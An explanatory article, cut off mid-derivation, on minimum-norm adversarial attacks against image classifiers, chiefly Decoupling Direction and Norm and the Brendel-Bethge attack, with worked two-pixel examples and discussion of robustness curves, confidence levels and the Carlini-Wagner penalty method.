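# Brendel-Bethge and Decoupling Direction and Norm: two minimum-norm adversarial attacks

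## What does a minimum-norm attack measure?

Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN, 2018) and the Brendel-Bethge attack (BB, 2019) are minimum-norm adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that look for the smallest change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier get that input wrong. Researchers use both to measure robustness, mainly in image classifiers. A model is more robust if it takes a larger change to make it fail.

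An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, computes a score, or logit, for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 0.7 for "fox". The logit margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score, which is 0.9 here. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero.

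An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier err. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to reach one chosen class, such as "fox". The obvious reason to care is security, since people try to get malware and spam past filters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, adds a second reason that applies even if nobody is attacking the system. A system that fails one time in a billion will almost certainly pass a million random trials (the chance of seeing a failure is just under 0.1%), but an adversary who searches for the failure may well find it.

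DDN and BB both assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows everything about the model, including its learned weights. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, the directions in which a small change to the pixels moves the scores fastest. This assumption deliberately favors the attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify it with Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands those who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

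### Four norms

"Smallest" needs a ruler. The perturbation is the list of differences between the changed and the original pixel values, and its size is a norm of that list. Four norms are in common use. Take an image of only three pixels, and change the first by 0.3, the second by −0.4 and the third not at all:

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many values changed | 2 |
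| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| L2 | the straight-line distance | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 0.4 |

(L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double the count, but the field calls it one.)

The numbers are close together for three pixels but far apart for real images. Adding 8/255 (about 0.031) to every one of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image produces a change of size 0.031 in L-infinity, about 1.7 in L2 and about 96 in L1. The usual test limits for CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of this size, are 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, so this change just meets the first limit but is more than three times the second and eight times the third. Robustness in one norm is also a poor guide to robustness in another. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared 20 CIFAR-10 models in *Adversarial Frontiers*,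 the most robust model in L-infinity ranked in the bottom half in each of the other three norms.

An input's distance from the decision boundary depends on both the logit margin and how steeply that margin falls. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) shows that for a two-class model with a straight boundary, the distance is exactly the margin divided by a norm of its gradient. That norm is the largest absolute entry when the perturbation is measured in L1, the L2 norm for L2, and the sum of absolute entries for L-infinity. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of (3, 4), the boundary is 1/4 away in L1, 1/5 in L2 and 1/7 in L-infinity. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so for them the formula is only a local approximation, but it is still useful for an attack that moves in small steps.

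None of the four norms matches human perception. Göpfert and colleagues point out that whether a person notices a change depends on the image, whereas a norm gives the same change the same size on every image. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits are a narrow model of real threats, but defend them because a model that fails even under these simple conditions will almost certainly fail under more complicated ones. That seems right, so a poor result under a norm limit is more informative than a good one.

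### Smallest change or worst error

Write $m(x)$ for the logit margin at input $x$ and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The minimum-norm problem, in the form that Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, use, is

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

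A minimum-norm attack minimizes the size of the perturbation, provided that the classifier errs and all $d$ pixel values stay valid. If the classifier already gets the clean image wrong, the smallest perturbation is zero. Otherwise the best perturbation ends at the decision boundary, because one that landed deeper in the wrong region could shrink a little and still work. L0 is the exception, since a smaller change to a pixel still counts as one changed pixel. An attacker who wants a more decisive error can require the margin to fall below some negative number instead of zero, and the absolute value of that number is the confidence level.

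A fixed-budget attack turns the problem around. The evaluator sets a maximum perturbation size $\varepsilon$ in advance, and the attack looks for the worst error within it:

$$\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

Here $y$ is the true class and $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the model's probability for the true class falls. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the field's workhorse. In the L-infinity version each iteration computes

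$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right).$$

Every pixel moves by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step is 0.01. If its gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The fourth step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53.

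PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful evaluator restarts it several times. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They allowed that there might be isolated worse errors that such attacks couldn't reach. BB later found errors that PGD had missed on Mądry and colleagues' own model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so the conjecture was somewhat too optimistic.

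### From five distances to a curve

A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, while a fixed-budget attack returns only whether it succeeded within the budget. Suppose model A classifies all five clean test images correctly, and a minimum-norm attack finds L2 distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. The median perturbation size is 0.5. Robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, can be calculated for any budget by counting the distances that exceed it. Three of the five distances exceed 0.45, so robust accuracy at that budget is 60%.

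Now take a model B with distances of 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and count again:

| Budget (L2) | Robust accuracy, model A | Robust accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 0% |

Plotting these numbers against the budget gives the robustness curve, which steps down at each image's distance. One minimum-norm run per model gives the whole curve. A PGD run with a budget of 0.45 gives only the second row of the table, and an evaluator who stopped there would call B the more robust model without learning that the order reverses at larger budgets.

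A fixed-budget attack can also measure distances. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search: run the attack on an image, keep the lower half of the budget range if it succeeds or the upper half if it fails, and repeat. Finding a distance between 0 and 2 to within 0.01 takes eight runs per image. A minimum-norm attack is therefore more convenient and needs less computation, but these advantages disappear if the evaluator cares about only one budget. Some evaluators do, with good reason, because if a defence's developers claim robustness up to an L2 size of 1.5, a successful attack at 1.6 does not refute them.

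Rankings of models at a single budget, however, have proved unreliable. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that the choice of budget can heavily bias such rankings and recommended robustness curves as the standard tool. Six years later, Scionis and colleagues tested this by re-running AutoAttack over a grid of budgets. AutoAttack is the fixed-budget combination of four attacks behind RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five ranks somewhere along the grid, and in L-infinity all ten models for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, moved by at least two. Some of this may be noise, because the curves bunch together at very small and very large budgets, where a handful of the 1,000 test images can reorder them. In L-infinity, they found only one pair of models whose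 curves crossed beyond the leaderboard's usual budget, but the L2 shifts look too large to dismiss as noise.

The norm can change the shape of the curve as well as its scale. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for straight boundaries, switching norms only stretches or compresses the curve. For a curved boundary, they construct points that all lie at L2 distance 1 from a parabola but at different L1 and L-infinity distances. The L2 curve then falls in a single drop, while the L1 and L-infinity curves fall in steps.

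### Why every distance is an upper bound

In practice, nobody knows the true minimum distances that this section has assumed so far. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.9, the minimum is at most 0.9, but the search may have missed a smaller perturbation. Every distance an attack returns is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and every robustness curve built from such distances lies on or above the true curve.

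The error always makes the model look more robust than it is. Suppose a weak attack returns distances twice as large as necessary for model A: 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.2. The measured median perturbation size doubles to 1.0, and the measured robust accuracy at 0.45 rises from 60% to 80%, although the model has not changed.

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), the paper that introduced DDN, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran three attacks on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues and measured its robust accuracy at an L2 perturbation size of 1.5. The model scored 93.1% under DeepFool, a fast attack from 2016 that treats the boundary as flat, 73.0% under the much slower Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), and 69.9% under DDN. When they kept the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks had found for each image, robust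 accuracy fell to 67.3%.

Even that estimate was far too high. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), which introduced BB, reports a median L2 distance of 1.15 for the attack on a model from the same source. If half the images can be attacked at a distance of 1.15 or less, robust accuracy at 1.5 can be at most about 50%. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different test images and a different release of the weights, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 17 points or more.

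Fixed-budget attacks share this weakness: when PGD fails on an image, a successful perturbation within the budget may still exist. Ruling one out requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example lies within some radius. Such proofs exist for some networks, mostly ones designed with the proof in mind, but as of 2019 Carlini and colleagues judged them intractable in general for even modestly sized networks. For most models, evaluators therefore have only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which they try to lower with better attacks.

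A working attack with no limit on the size of its changes should succeed on every image, since it can always replace the image with a picture of something else. In L-infinity, a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image a uniform grey. A success rate below 100% in a minimum-norm attack is therefore a fault in the attack rather than evidence of robustness in the model. DeepFool succeeded on 91.6% of images for the model above. When computing the median distance, Rony and colleagues counted each failure as the distance to a grey image, so that an attack couldn't look better by failing on the hard images.

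Brendel and colleagues list poor settings, too few steps and gradient masking as reasons that attacks fall short. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though small adversarial perturbations exist. For example, the output may be so saturated that the computed gradient is zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks. It can cause DDN, BB and other attacks that follow gradients to miss these small perturbations.

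### Where DDN and BB came from

By 2018, many defences had looked strong until someone attacked them properly. Brendel and colleagues counted roughly two hundred published defences, of which researchers widely accepted fewer than a handful as effective. The field clearly needed better measurement, but the existing tools were slow. C&W found small L2 perturbations but often took thousands of iterations per image.

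Rony and colleagues, at ÉTS Montreal and the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, released DDN in November 2018. They wanted an L2 attack fast enough to use during model training, and their methods took first place for untargeted attacks in that year's Adversarial Vision Challenge, a public competition. Brendel and colleagues at the University of Tübingen released BB in July 2019, and later papers named it after its first and last authors, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge. BB builds on the boundary attack, an earlier method from the same group that uses only the predicted label and therefore needs a great many passes through the model. BB also uses gradients, and it works in all four norms.

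DDN starts at the original image. At each iteration, it lowers its perturbation budget if the classifier currently errs, raises it if not, and takes a step with that budget. BB starts at an image that the classifier gets wrong, often far from the original, and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

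## How does an attack ask for a given confidence, and why is the search hard?

To ask for a confidence level of $\kappa$ (kappa), a minimum-norm attack requires the margin to fall to $-\kappa$ or lower, instead of just below zero:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) \le -\kappa \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, call the ordinary case of $\kappa$ = 0 a "zero-confidence attack" because its results usually lie on the boundary.

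### A two-pixel example

Take a two-class model whose input has only two pixels, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and whose logit margin is

$$m(z) = 10\,(1 - z_1 - 2z_2).$$

The original input is (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is 4. Brightening the first pixel lowers the margin by 10 per unit, and brightening the second lowers it by 20, so the gradient is (−10, −20) and its L2 norm is √500, or 22.36. Because the boundary is a straight line, the exact distance to it is the margin divided by the gradient norm, 4/22.36 = 0.179. The shortest path changes the second pixel twice as much as the first and ends at (0.28, 0.36).

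With a positive $\kappa$, the margin has to fall by $4 + \kappa$ instead of 4, and the distance becomes

$$\frac{m(x) + \kappa}{\|\nabla m\|_2} = \frac{4 + \kappa}{22.36}.$$

Converting the margin into a probability makes $\kappa$ easier to choose. Classifiers usually do this with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the wrong class has probability $1/(1+e^{m})$. For a probability of 90%, the wrong class must be nine times as probable as the true one, so $\kappa$ is ln 9, or about 2.20.

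| Probability of the wrong class | $\kappa$ | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.179 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.277 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.384 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.488 |

A perturbation that causes an error with 90% confidence is 55% larger than one that only just causes an error. The increase is also 55% in L1 and L-infinity, because for a straight boundary the norm changes only the denominator.

With more than two classes, $\kappa$ no longer determines the probability, because the margin compares the true class only with the highest-scoring wrong class. In a ten-class model at $\kappa$ = 2.20, all nine wrong classes could be tied at 11% each. A targeted attack gives a stronger guarantee if the target's score must exceed every other class's by $\kappa$. In the same model, the target's probability is then at least 50% at $\kappa$ = 2.20, and guaranteeing 90% requires a $\kappa$ of ln 81, or 4.39.

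Real networks have curved boundaries and changing gradients, but the example's formula is still a reasonable first guess at how distance grows with $\kappa$. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced C&W, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images to an adversarial example, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target class's logit changed almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9. However, these lines ended at the adversarial example, and the network may behave differently beyond it.

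### Why projection doesn't solve the problem

PGD enforces its constraint with simple arithmetic that doesn't involve the model. For example, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has an L2 norm of 0.5. If the budget is 0.25, PGD multiplies the perturbation by 0.25/0.5 and gets (0.15, 0.2), the nearest perturbation within the budget.

In the minimum-norm problem, the constraint is on the model's output. Projecting a point onto the set of misclassified inputs would mean finding the nearest misclassified input, which for the original image is the problem the attack has to solve. The two-pixel model has a formula for the answer because its misclassified inputs all lie on one side of a straight line. A deep network has no such formula, which is why Rony and colleagues call finding the closest adversarial example the harder of the two tasks.

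The search is harder still because the misclassified inputs of a deep network generally don't form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as is true of a norm ball. Suppose a one-pixel model predicts "dog" below 0.2, "cat" between 0.2 and 0.8, and "fox" above 0.8. For a cat image, 0.1 and 0.9 are both errors, but 0.5, halfway between them, is correct. If the original value is 0.45, the nearest error is 0.25 away, on the dog side. A search that starts towards "fox" stops near 0.8, which is 0.35 away, and nothing around that point indicates that a closer error exists.

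Zhang and colleagues note that the fixed-budget problem has a convex constraint and a non-convex objective, while the minimum-norm problem has a convex objective and a non-convex constraint. Neither is easy to solve exactly, but a fixed-budget attacker always has a perturbation within the budget and only has to improve it. A minimum-norm attacker must first find a perturbation that causes an error, then shrink it while preserving the error.

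An untargeted attack also has to choose which wrong class to aim for, and the class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. In the earlier example of a cat photograph, "dog" trailed "cat" by 0.9 and "fox" trailed it by 3.4. If the gradients of those two differences have norms of 1 and 10, and the boundaries are straight, "dog" is 0.9 away and "fox" only 0.34. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the distance to every class at each step, as DeepFool does. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less accurate substitute for attacking every class in turn and keeping the closest result.

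Zhang and colleagues' method, MarginAttack, alternates between moving the input towards the boundary and moving it closer to the original while keeping the margin roughly constant. Their proof of convergence applies only once the input is near a local optimum that is the only one in its neighbourhood. It does not rule out a smaller perturbation elsewhere.

### Penalties and the Carlini-Wagner attack

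The older answer was to drop the awkward constraint and charge for violating it. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues added a classification loss to the squared size of the perturbation and minimized the weighted sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that gave the attack its name. C&W follows the same plan with a better loss. Its untargeted L2 version minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + C \cdot \max\big(m(x+\delta),\, -\kappa\big).$$

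The first term pulls the input back towards the original, and the second pushes the margin down. Once the margin reaches $-\kappa$, the second term is constant, so its gradient is zero and only the pull towards the original remains. The positive constant $C$ weights the second term relative to the first. In L-BFGS the constant multiplies the distance instead, so a large value there acts like a small one here. A targeted attack replaces $m$ with the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score.

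In the two-pixel model, we can work out the right $C$ by hand. At distance $d$ along the shortest path, the pull has strength $2d$ and the push has strength $22.36\,C$, so they balance at $d = 11.18\,C$, unless the margin reaches $-\kappa$ first. With $C = 0.01$, the search settles at a distance of 0.112, where the margin is still 1.5, and the attack fails. Reaching the boundary takes a $C$ of at least 0.016, and reaching 90% confidence in the wrong class takes 0.025. In general, for a straight boundary, $C$ must be at least twice the required distance divided by the gradient norm. To set $C$ this way, an attacker would already need to know the distance that the attack is meant to find.

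If the constant is too large, gradient descent has trouble reaching the minimum, which in this example stays at the boundary for any $C$ above 0.016. With $C$ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step of plain gradient descent covers 0.224, which is 25% too far. With $C$ = 10 it covers 2.24 and leaves the valid pixel range. The distance term then shrinks the perturbation by only 2% per iteration. On a curved boundary, a step this large can also end in the wrong place. Carlini and Wagner describe such a search as overly greedy, because it follows whatever lowers the loss fastest and ignores distance.

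They therefore also use a modified binary search to find the smallest $C$ that produces a success. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. The smallest successful $C$ gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

No single constant suits a whole dataset. When Rony and colleagues ran C&W on MNIST and recorded the best constant for each image, the values ranged from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^5$ (32), a factor of about 65,000. Models trained on adversarial examples often needed higher values. The straight-boundary rule may explain this, since a larger distance and a gentler slope both raise the required constant.

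Searching over $C$ uses up iterations. Rony and colleagues tried C&W on ImageNet with at most 100 iterations per image. When they divided these among four values of $C$, the mean L2 distance was 1.58. Using all 100 on one value, which they had tuned for the dataset beforehand, reduced it to 0.99. The full attack, with nine values and up to 10,000 iterations for each, reached 0.47. DDN and BB don't need the constant, because DDN adjusts the size of the perturbation directly and BB stays near the boundary.

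Much of C&W's strength comes from its choice of loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and found that the worst, cross-entropy, produced perturbations about three times as large as the best did. Earlier work had mostly recommended cross-entropy. A confident model's probabilities barely change near the original image and then change very quickly. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search was about a million times too large by the end. Logits change much more evenly, so a fixed constant can work throughout.

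Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1, so Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and search over $w$, which can take any value. They start the search from several random points near the original image to reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum.

The penalty form adapts less easily to other norms. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for a second pixel that has changed almost as much, and the search swings back and forth between the two. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold, which they lowered by 10% at a time. Gradients don't help minimize L0, so they ran the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that seemed to matter least, until the attack failed.

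In 2016, C&W's L0 and L2 versions found perturbations two to ten times smaller than the best earlier attacks, and all three versions succeeded on every image. They also broke defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the logits so large that the probabilities rounded to 0 or 1 and the gradients of the usual loss rounded to zero, an effect called gradient masking. C&W works on the logits, so it was largely unaffected. Distillation raised its mean L2 distance for randomly chosen targets only from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. However, C&W typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks.

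### Adding a confidence level to DDN and BB

Neither DDN nor BB has a $\kappa$ in its published form, but adding one is easy in principle.

In DDN, the condition for lowering the perturbation budget becomes $m(x) \le -\kappa$. The step direction can stay the same because DDN follows the cross-entropy loss, which keeps growing after the input crosses the boundary. With two classes, raising this loss is equivalent to lowering the margin. With more classes, raising it lowers the true class's probability without targeting a particular other class, so it may be a less direct way to reach a large negative margin.

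BB follows the set of points where a differentiable function equals zero. For ordinary misclassification, that function is the margin $m(x)$. Using $m(x) + \kappa$ instead moves the boundary deeper into the wrong class and leaves the gradient formula unchanged, because $\kappa$ is a constant. The starting image must also satisfy the stricter condition. Brendel and colleagues call extensions to other criteria "trivial" as long as the boundary has this differentiable form. The algebra supports this, but their experiments cover only plain targeted and untargeted misclassification. In the body of their paper, Rony and colleagues mention $\kappa$ only when they describe C&W. Their results also count any misclassification as a success or, for targeted attacks, any classification as the target class.

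Foolbox, a Python library of attacks from the Tübingen group behind BB, leaves a similar gap. Its introductory report, *Foolbox* (2017), makes the definition of "adversarial" a separate component that users can replace. Version 2 included a criterion that accepts an input only if the probability of a chosen class exceeds a set value, such as 99%. Version 3 has a confidence setting for C&W and its L1-oriented variant EAD, but not for DDN or any of the four BB versions. DDN's only settings are the initial budget, the number of steps and the rate at which the budget changes. A custom yes-or-no criterion would be enough for DDN's budget rule, but BB also needs the value of the shifted margin to estimate how far away its boundary is.

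Adding $\kappa$ to the true class's logit avoids this difficulty without changing either attack. It raises the margin by exactly $\kappa$, so an ordinary untargeted attack on the altered model looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the original model misclassify with confidence at least $\kappa$. In the two-pixel example, adding 2.20 raises the starting margin to 6.20, and the distance to the new boundary is again 0.277. For a targeted attack, one subtracts $\kappa$ from the target's logit instead.

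### When zero is the right choice

Robustness evaluations normally set $\kappa$ to zero because robust accuracy counts every error, regardless of the model's confidence. A higher value would make a model look more robust than it is. For example, an attack with a budget of 0.2 can fool the two-pixel model, but an evaluator who required 90% confidence would record the model as robust at that budget.

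A positive $\kappa$ also makes models hard to compare, because each model has its own scale of logits. Multiplying both logits of the two-pixel model by 100 changes neither its predictions nor the distance to the boundary, which is still 0.179, so the scale has no effect at $\kappa$ = 0. But a $\kappa$ of 2.20 now adds only 0.001 to the distance instead of 0.098. Real networks can differ by a similar factor. Carlini and Wagner found that the total absolute size of the logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a defensively distilled one.

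A tiny positive value is harmless and often useful. An input exactly on the boundary is a tie rather than an error, so Zhang and colleagues note that attackers commonly require a slightly negative margin to ensure the result is misclassified. Larger values suit attacks on systems that act only on confident predictions. If the two-pixel model referred every prediction below 90% to a person, the relevant distance would be 0.277.

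High confidence is mainly useful for transfer, in which an attacker without access to the target model builds adversarial examples on a substitute and hopes they also fool the target. Two models rarely have identical boundaries, so an example that only just fools one may not fool the other. At its default confidence of zero, C&W generally produces examples close to the boundary, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes, and high-confidence examples generally lie further away. Suppose the target has a margin of $10(1.05 - z_1 - 2z_2)$, which puts its boundary slightly further out than the two-pixel model's. The zero-confidence example (0.28, 0.36) has a margin of 0.5 there, so the target still classifies it correctly. The 90% example, at about (0.324, 0.448), has a margin of −1.7 and fools both models.

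Carlini and Wagner tested transfer on real networks with $\kappa$ between 0 and 40, and showed that high-confidence examples made on an ordinary network could fool a defensively distilled one. They recommended routinely testing new defences this way, since a defence that masks its own gradients may still fail on examples from a model that doesn't mask them.

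## How does Decoupling Direction and Norm work?

C&W balances the loss against the size of the perturbation in a single sum, while DDN handles the two separately. In DDN, the gradient of the loss determines the perturbation's direction, and a separate rule sets its length.

### One iteration, step by step

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. It is 0.02 when that probability is 98% and 2.3 when it is 10%, so raising the loss lowers the probability of the true class.

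DDN keeps track of a current point $\tilde{x}$, which starts at the original image $x$, a perturbation $\delta$, which starts at zero, and a radius $\varepsilon$, which Rony and colleagues started at 1. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Pass the current point through the model, note the predicted class, and compute the gradient $g$ of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels.
2. Scale the gradient to length 1, multiply it by a step size $\alpha$, and add the result to the perturbation.
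3. Multiply the radius by $1-\gamma$ if the classifier erred on the current point, or by $1+\gamma$ if it didn't. The usual $\gamma$ is 0.05, so the radius changes by 5%.
4. Rescale the perturbation so that its L2 norm equals the new radius, and add it to the original image.
5. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 and, if wanted, round it to the nearest of the 256 levels that an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

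In symbols, the update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \varepsilon \leftarrow (1 \mp \gamma)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \tilde{x} \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\!\left(x + \varepsilon\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}\right).$$

DDN returns the smallest perturbation that caused an error at any iteration, which is often not the last perturbation it tried. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, because the forward pass used to compute the gradient also gives the predicted class. For a targeted attack, DDN uses the target class as the label, steps against the gradient instead of along it, and counts only a prediction of the target class as a success.

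Clipping can make the perturbation shorter than the radius but never longer, because it only moves pixels back towards their original values. DDN measures the perturbation after clipping and rounding, so it reports the actual distance between the original and adversarial images.

The two-pixel model from the previous section shows how steps 2 to 4 work together. Its margin is $10(1 - z_1 - 2z_2)$, and the original input is (0.2, 0.2). Suppose the search has reached the perturbation (0.42, 0), which changes only the first pixel. The margin there is −0.2, so the classifier is wrong, but the perturbation is more than twice as long as necessary. With a step size of 0.1, the gradient step takes it to about (0.465, 0.089). The radius falls by 5% to 0.399, and rescaling gives (0.392, 0.075). Although the perturbation is now shorter, the margin has fallen to −1.43, because the gradient step turned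 the perturbation towards a better direction. The radius can now shrink several more times before the classifier gets the input right again.

### Why the gradient needs a fixed length

Cross-entropy performed worst of the losses Carlini and Wagner tried for C&W, because its gradient is tiny while the model's prediction is nearly certain and then grows enormously during the search. DDN can still use cross-entropy because its steps depend only on the gradient's direction, not its length.

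With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy is the gradient of the margin multiplied by minus the probability of the wrong class. Its length is therefore

$$\|g\|_2 = \frac{\|\nabla m\|_2}{1+e^{m}}.$$

In the two-pixel model, the margin's gradient has a norm of 22.36 everywhere. At the original input, where the margin is 4, the wrong class has a probability of 1.8% and the cross-entropy gradient has a norm of 0.40. At the boundary its norm is 11.2, 28 times as large. If the starting margin were 20, the initial norm would be about 0.00000005, and it would grow by a factor of about 240 million on the way to the boundary. A learning rate large enough to start moving the input would later move it millions of units past the boundary.

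Dividing the gradient by its length keeps only its direction, so each step has length $\alpha$ whether the model's confidence is high or low.

Scaling can't help if the model is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. A zero gradient has no direction, and the published pseudocode would divide zero by zero. Pintor and colleagues, who later extended DDN to other norms, replaced the cross-entropy with the logit margin partly because the margin is less prone to this kind of saturation.

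The cross-entropy also affects which wrong class an untargeted attack moves towards. Its gradient is a sum of the directions towards every wrong class, each weighted by that class's probability. In the earlier cat example, "dog" had a probability of 28% and "fox" 2.3%, but the fox boundary was closer because the score difference fell ten times as steeply in that direction. Their contributions to the gradient are therefore 0.28 and 0.23, almost equal. If the two directions are perpendicular and the boundaries straight, a first step rescaled to a radius of 1.05 moves 0.81 towards "dog" and 0.67 towards "fox". The 0.81 is just short of the 0.9 needed to overturn the cat's lead over "dog", but the 0.67 is well above the 0.34 needed for "fox". DDN can therefore reach a class that looked unlikely at the start without estimating the distance to each class, although it isn't guaranteed to reach the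 nearest one.

### A complete run on two pixels

Start the two-pixel attack with a radius of 0.6 and $\gamma$ = 0.05. The exact distance to the boundary is 0.1789. The model classifies the original input correctly, so the first iteration raises the radius to 0.63, well past the boundary. The next 24 iterations all find an error and lower the radius by 5% each:

| Iteration | Radius after the update | Margin | Does the classifier err? |
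|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6300 | −10.09 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5985 | −9.38 | yes |
| 25 | 0.1840 | −0.11 | yes |
| 26 | 0.1748 | 0.09 | no |
| 27 | 0.1835 | −0.10 | yes |
| 28 | 0.1743 | 0.10 | no |
| 47 | 0.1790 | −0.002 | yes |

After iteration 25, the radius swings from one side of the boundary to the other. A reduction followed by an increase doesn't return it to where it was, because

$$(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma) = 1-\gamma^2.$$

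With $\gamma$ = 0.05, this product is 0.9975, so each pair of iterations lowers the best distance by 0.25%, a much finer search than the 5% steps suggest. After 11 pairs, at iteration 47, the distance is 0.17896, only 0.04% above the minimum. The next pair ends just short of the boundary, and a further increase takes the radius to 0.187. Storing the result from iteration 47 was useful because no later iteration, up to the hundredth, improves on it.

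The same arithmetic gives a rough guarantee for any straight boundary once the perturbation points in the right direction. The first descent stops at most about 5% beyond the minimum distance. It then takes at most 20 pairs, or 40 iterations, to bring the best distance within 0.25% of the minimum. With a larger $\gamma$, the attack gets close to the boundary sooner but searches more coarsely afterwards. With $\gamma$ = 0.3, each pair would lower the radius by 9%.

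The direction never changed in this run because the margin has the same gradient everywhere. In a real network, the direction changes until it settles where the sphere of radius $\varepsilon$ just touches the decision boundary. There the gradient is parallel to the perturbation, so a step only lengthens the perturbation, and rescaling undoes this. This holds at the nearest point of the boundary, but it can also hold at a point that is only nearer than the boundary points around it, and DDN cannot distinguish the two.

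Rounding slightly increases the smallest distance the attack can reach. On an 8-bit scale, the original input is (51, 51), and the exact solution would be (71.4, 91.8). Rounding gives (71, 92), which lies exactly on the boundary and is a tie. The nearest 8-bit input that the model misclassifies is (72, 92), at a distance of 0.181, compared with 0.179 for the exact solution.

### Choosing gamma and alpha

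Rony and colleagues derived $\gamma$ from the smallest change that an 8-bit image allows, which is one pixel value by one level, or 1/255. Because of rounding, a change of between 0.5 and 1.5 levels becomes a change of one level. They therefore asked that the attack be able to bring its radius below 1.5/255 = 3/510, or about 0.0059, within the $K$ iterations available. If every iteration lowers the radius, this requires

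$$\varepsilon_0(1-\gamma)^K < \frac{3}{510}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma > 1 - \left(\frac{3}{510\,\varepsilon_0}\right)^{1/K}.$$

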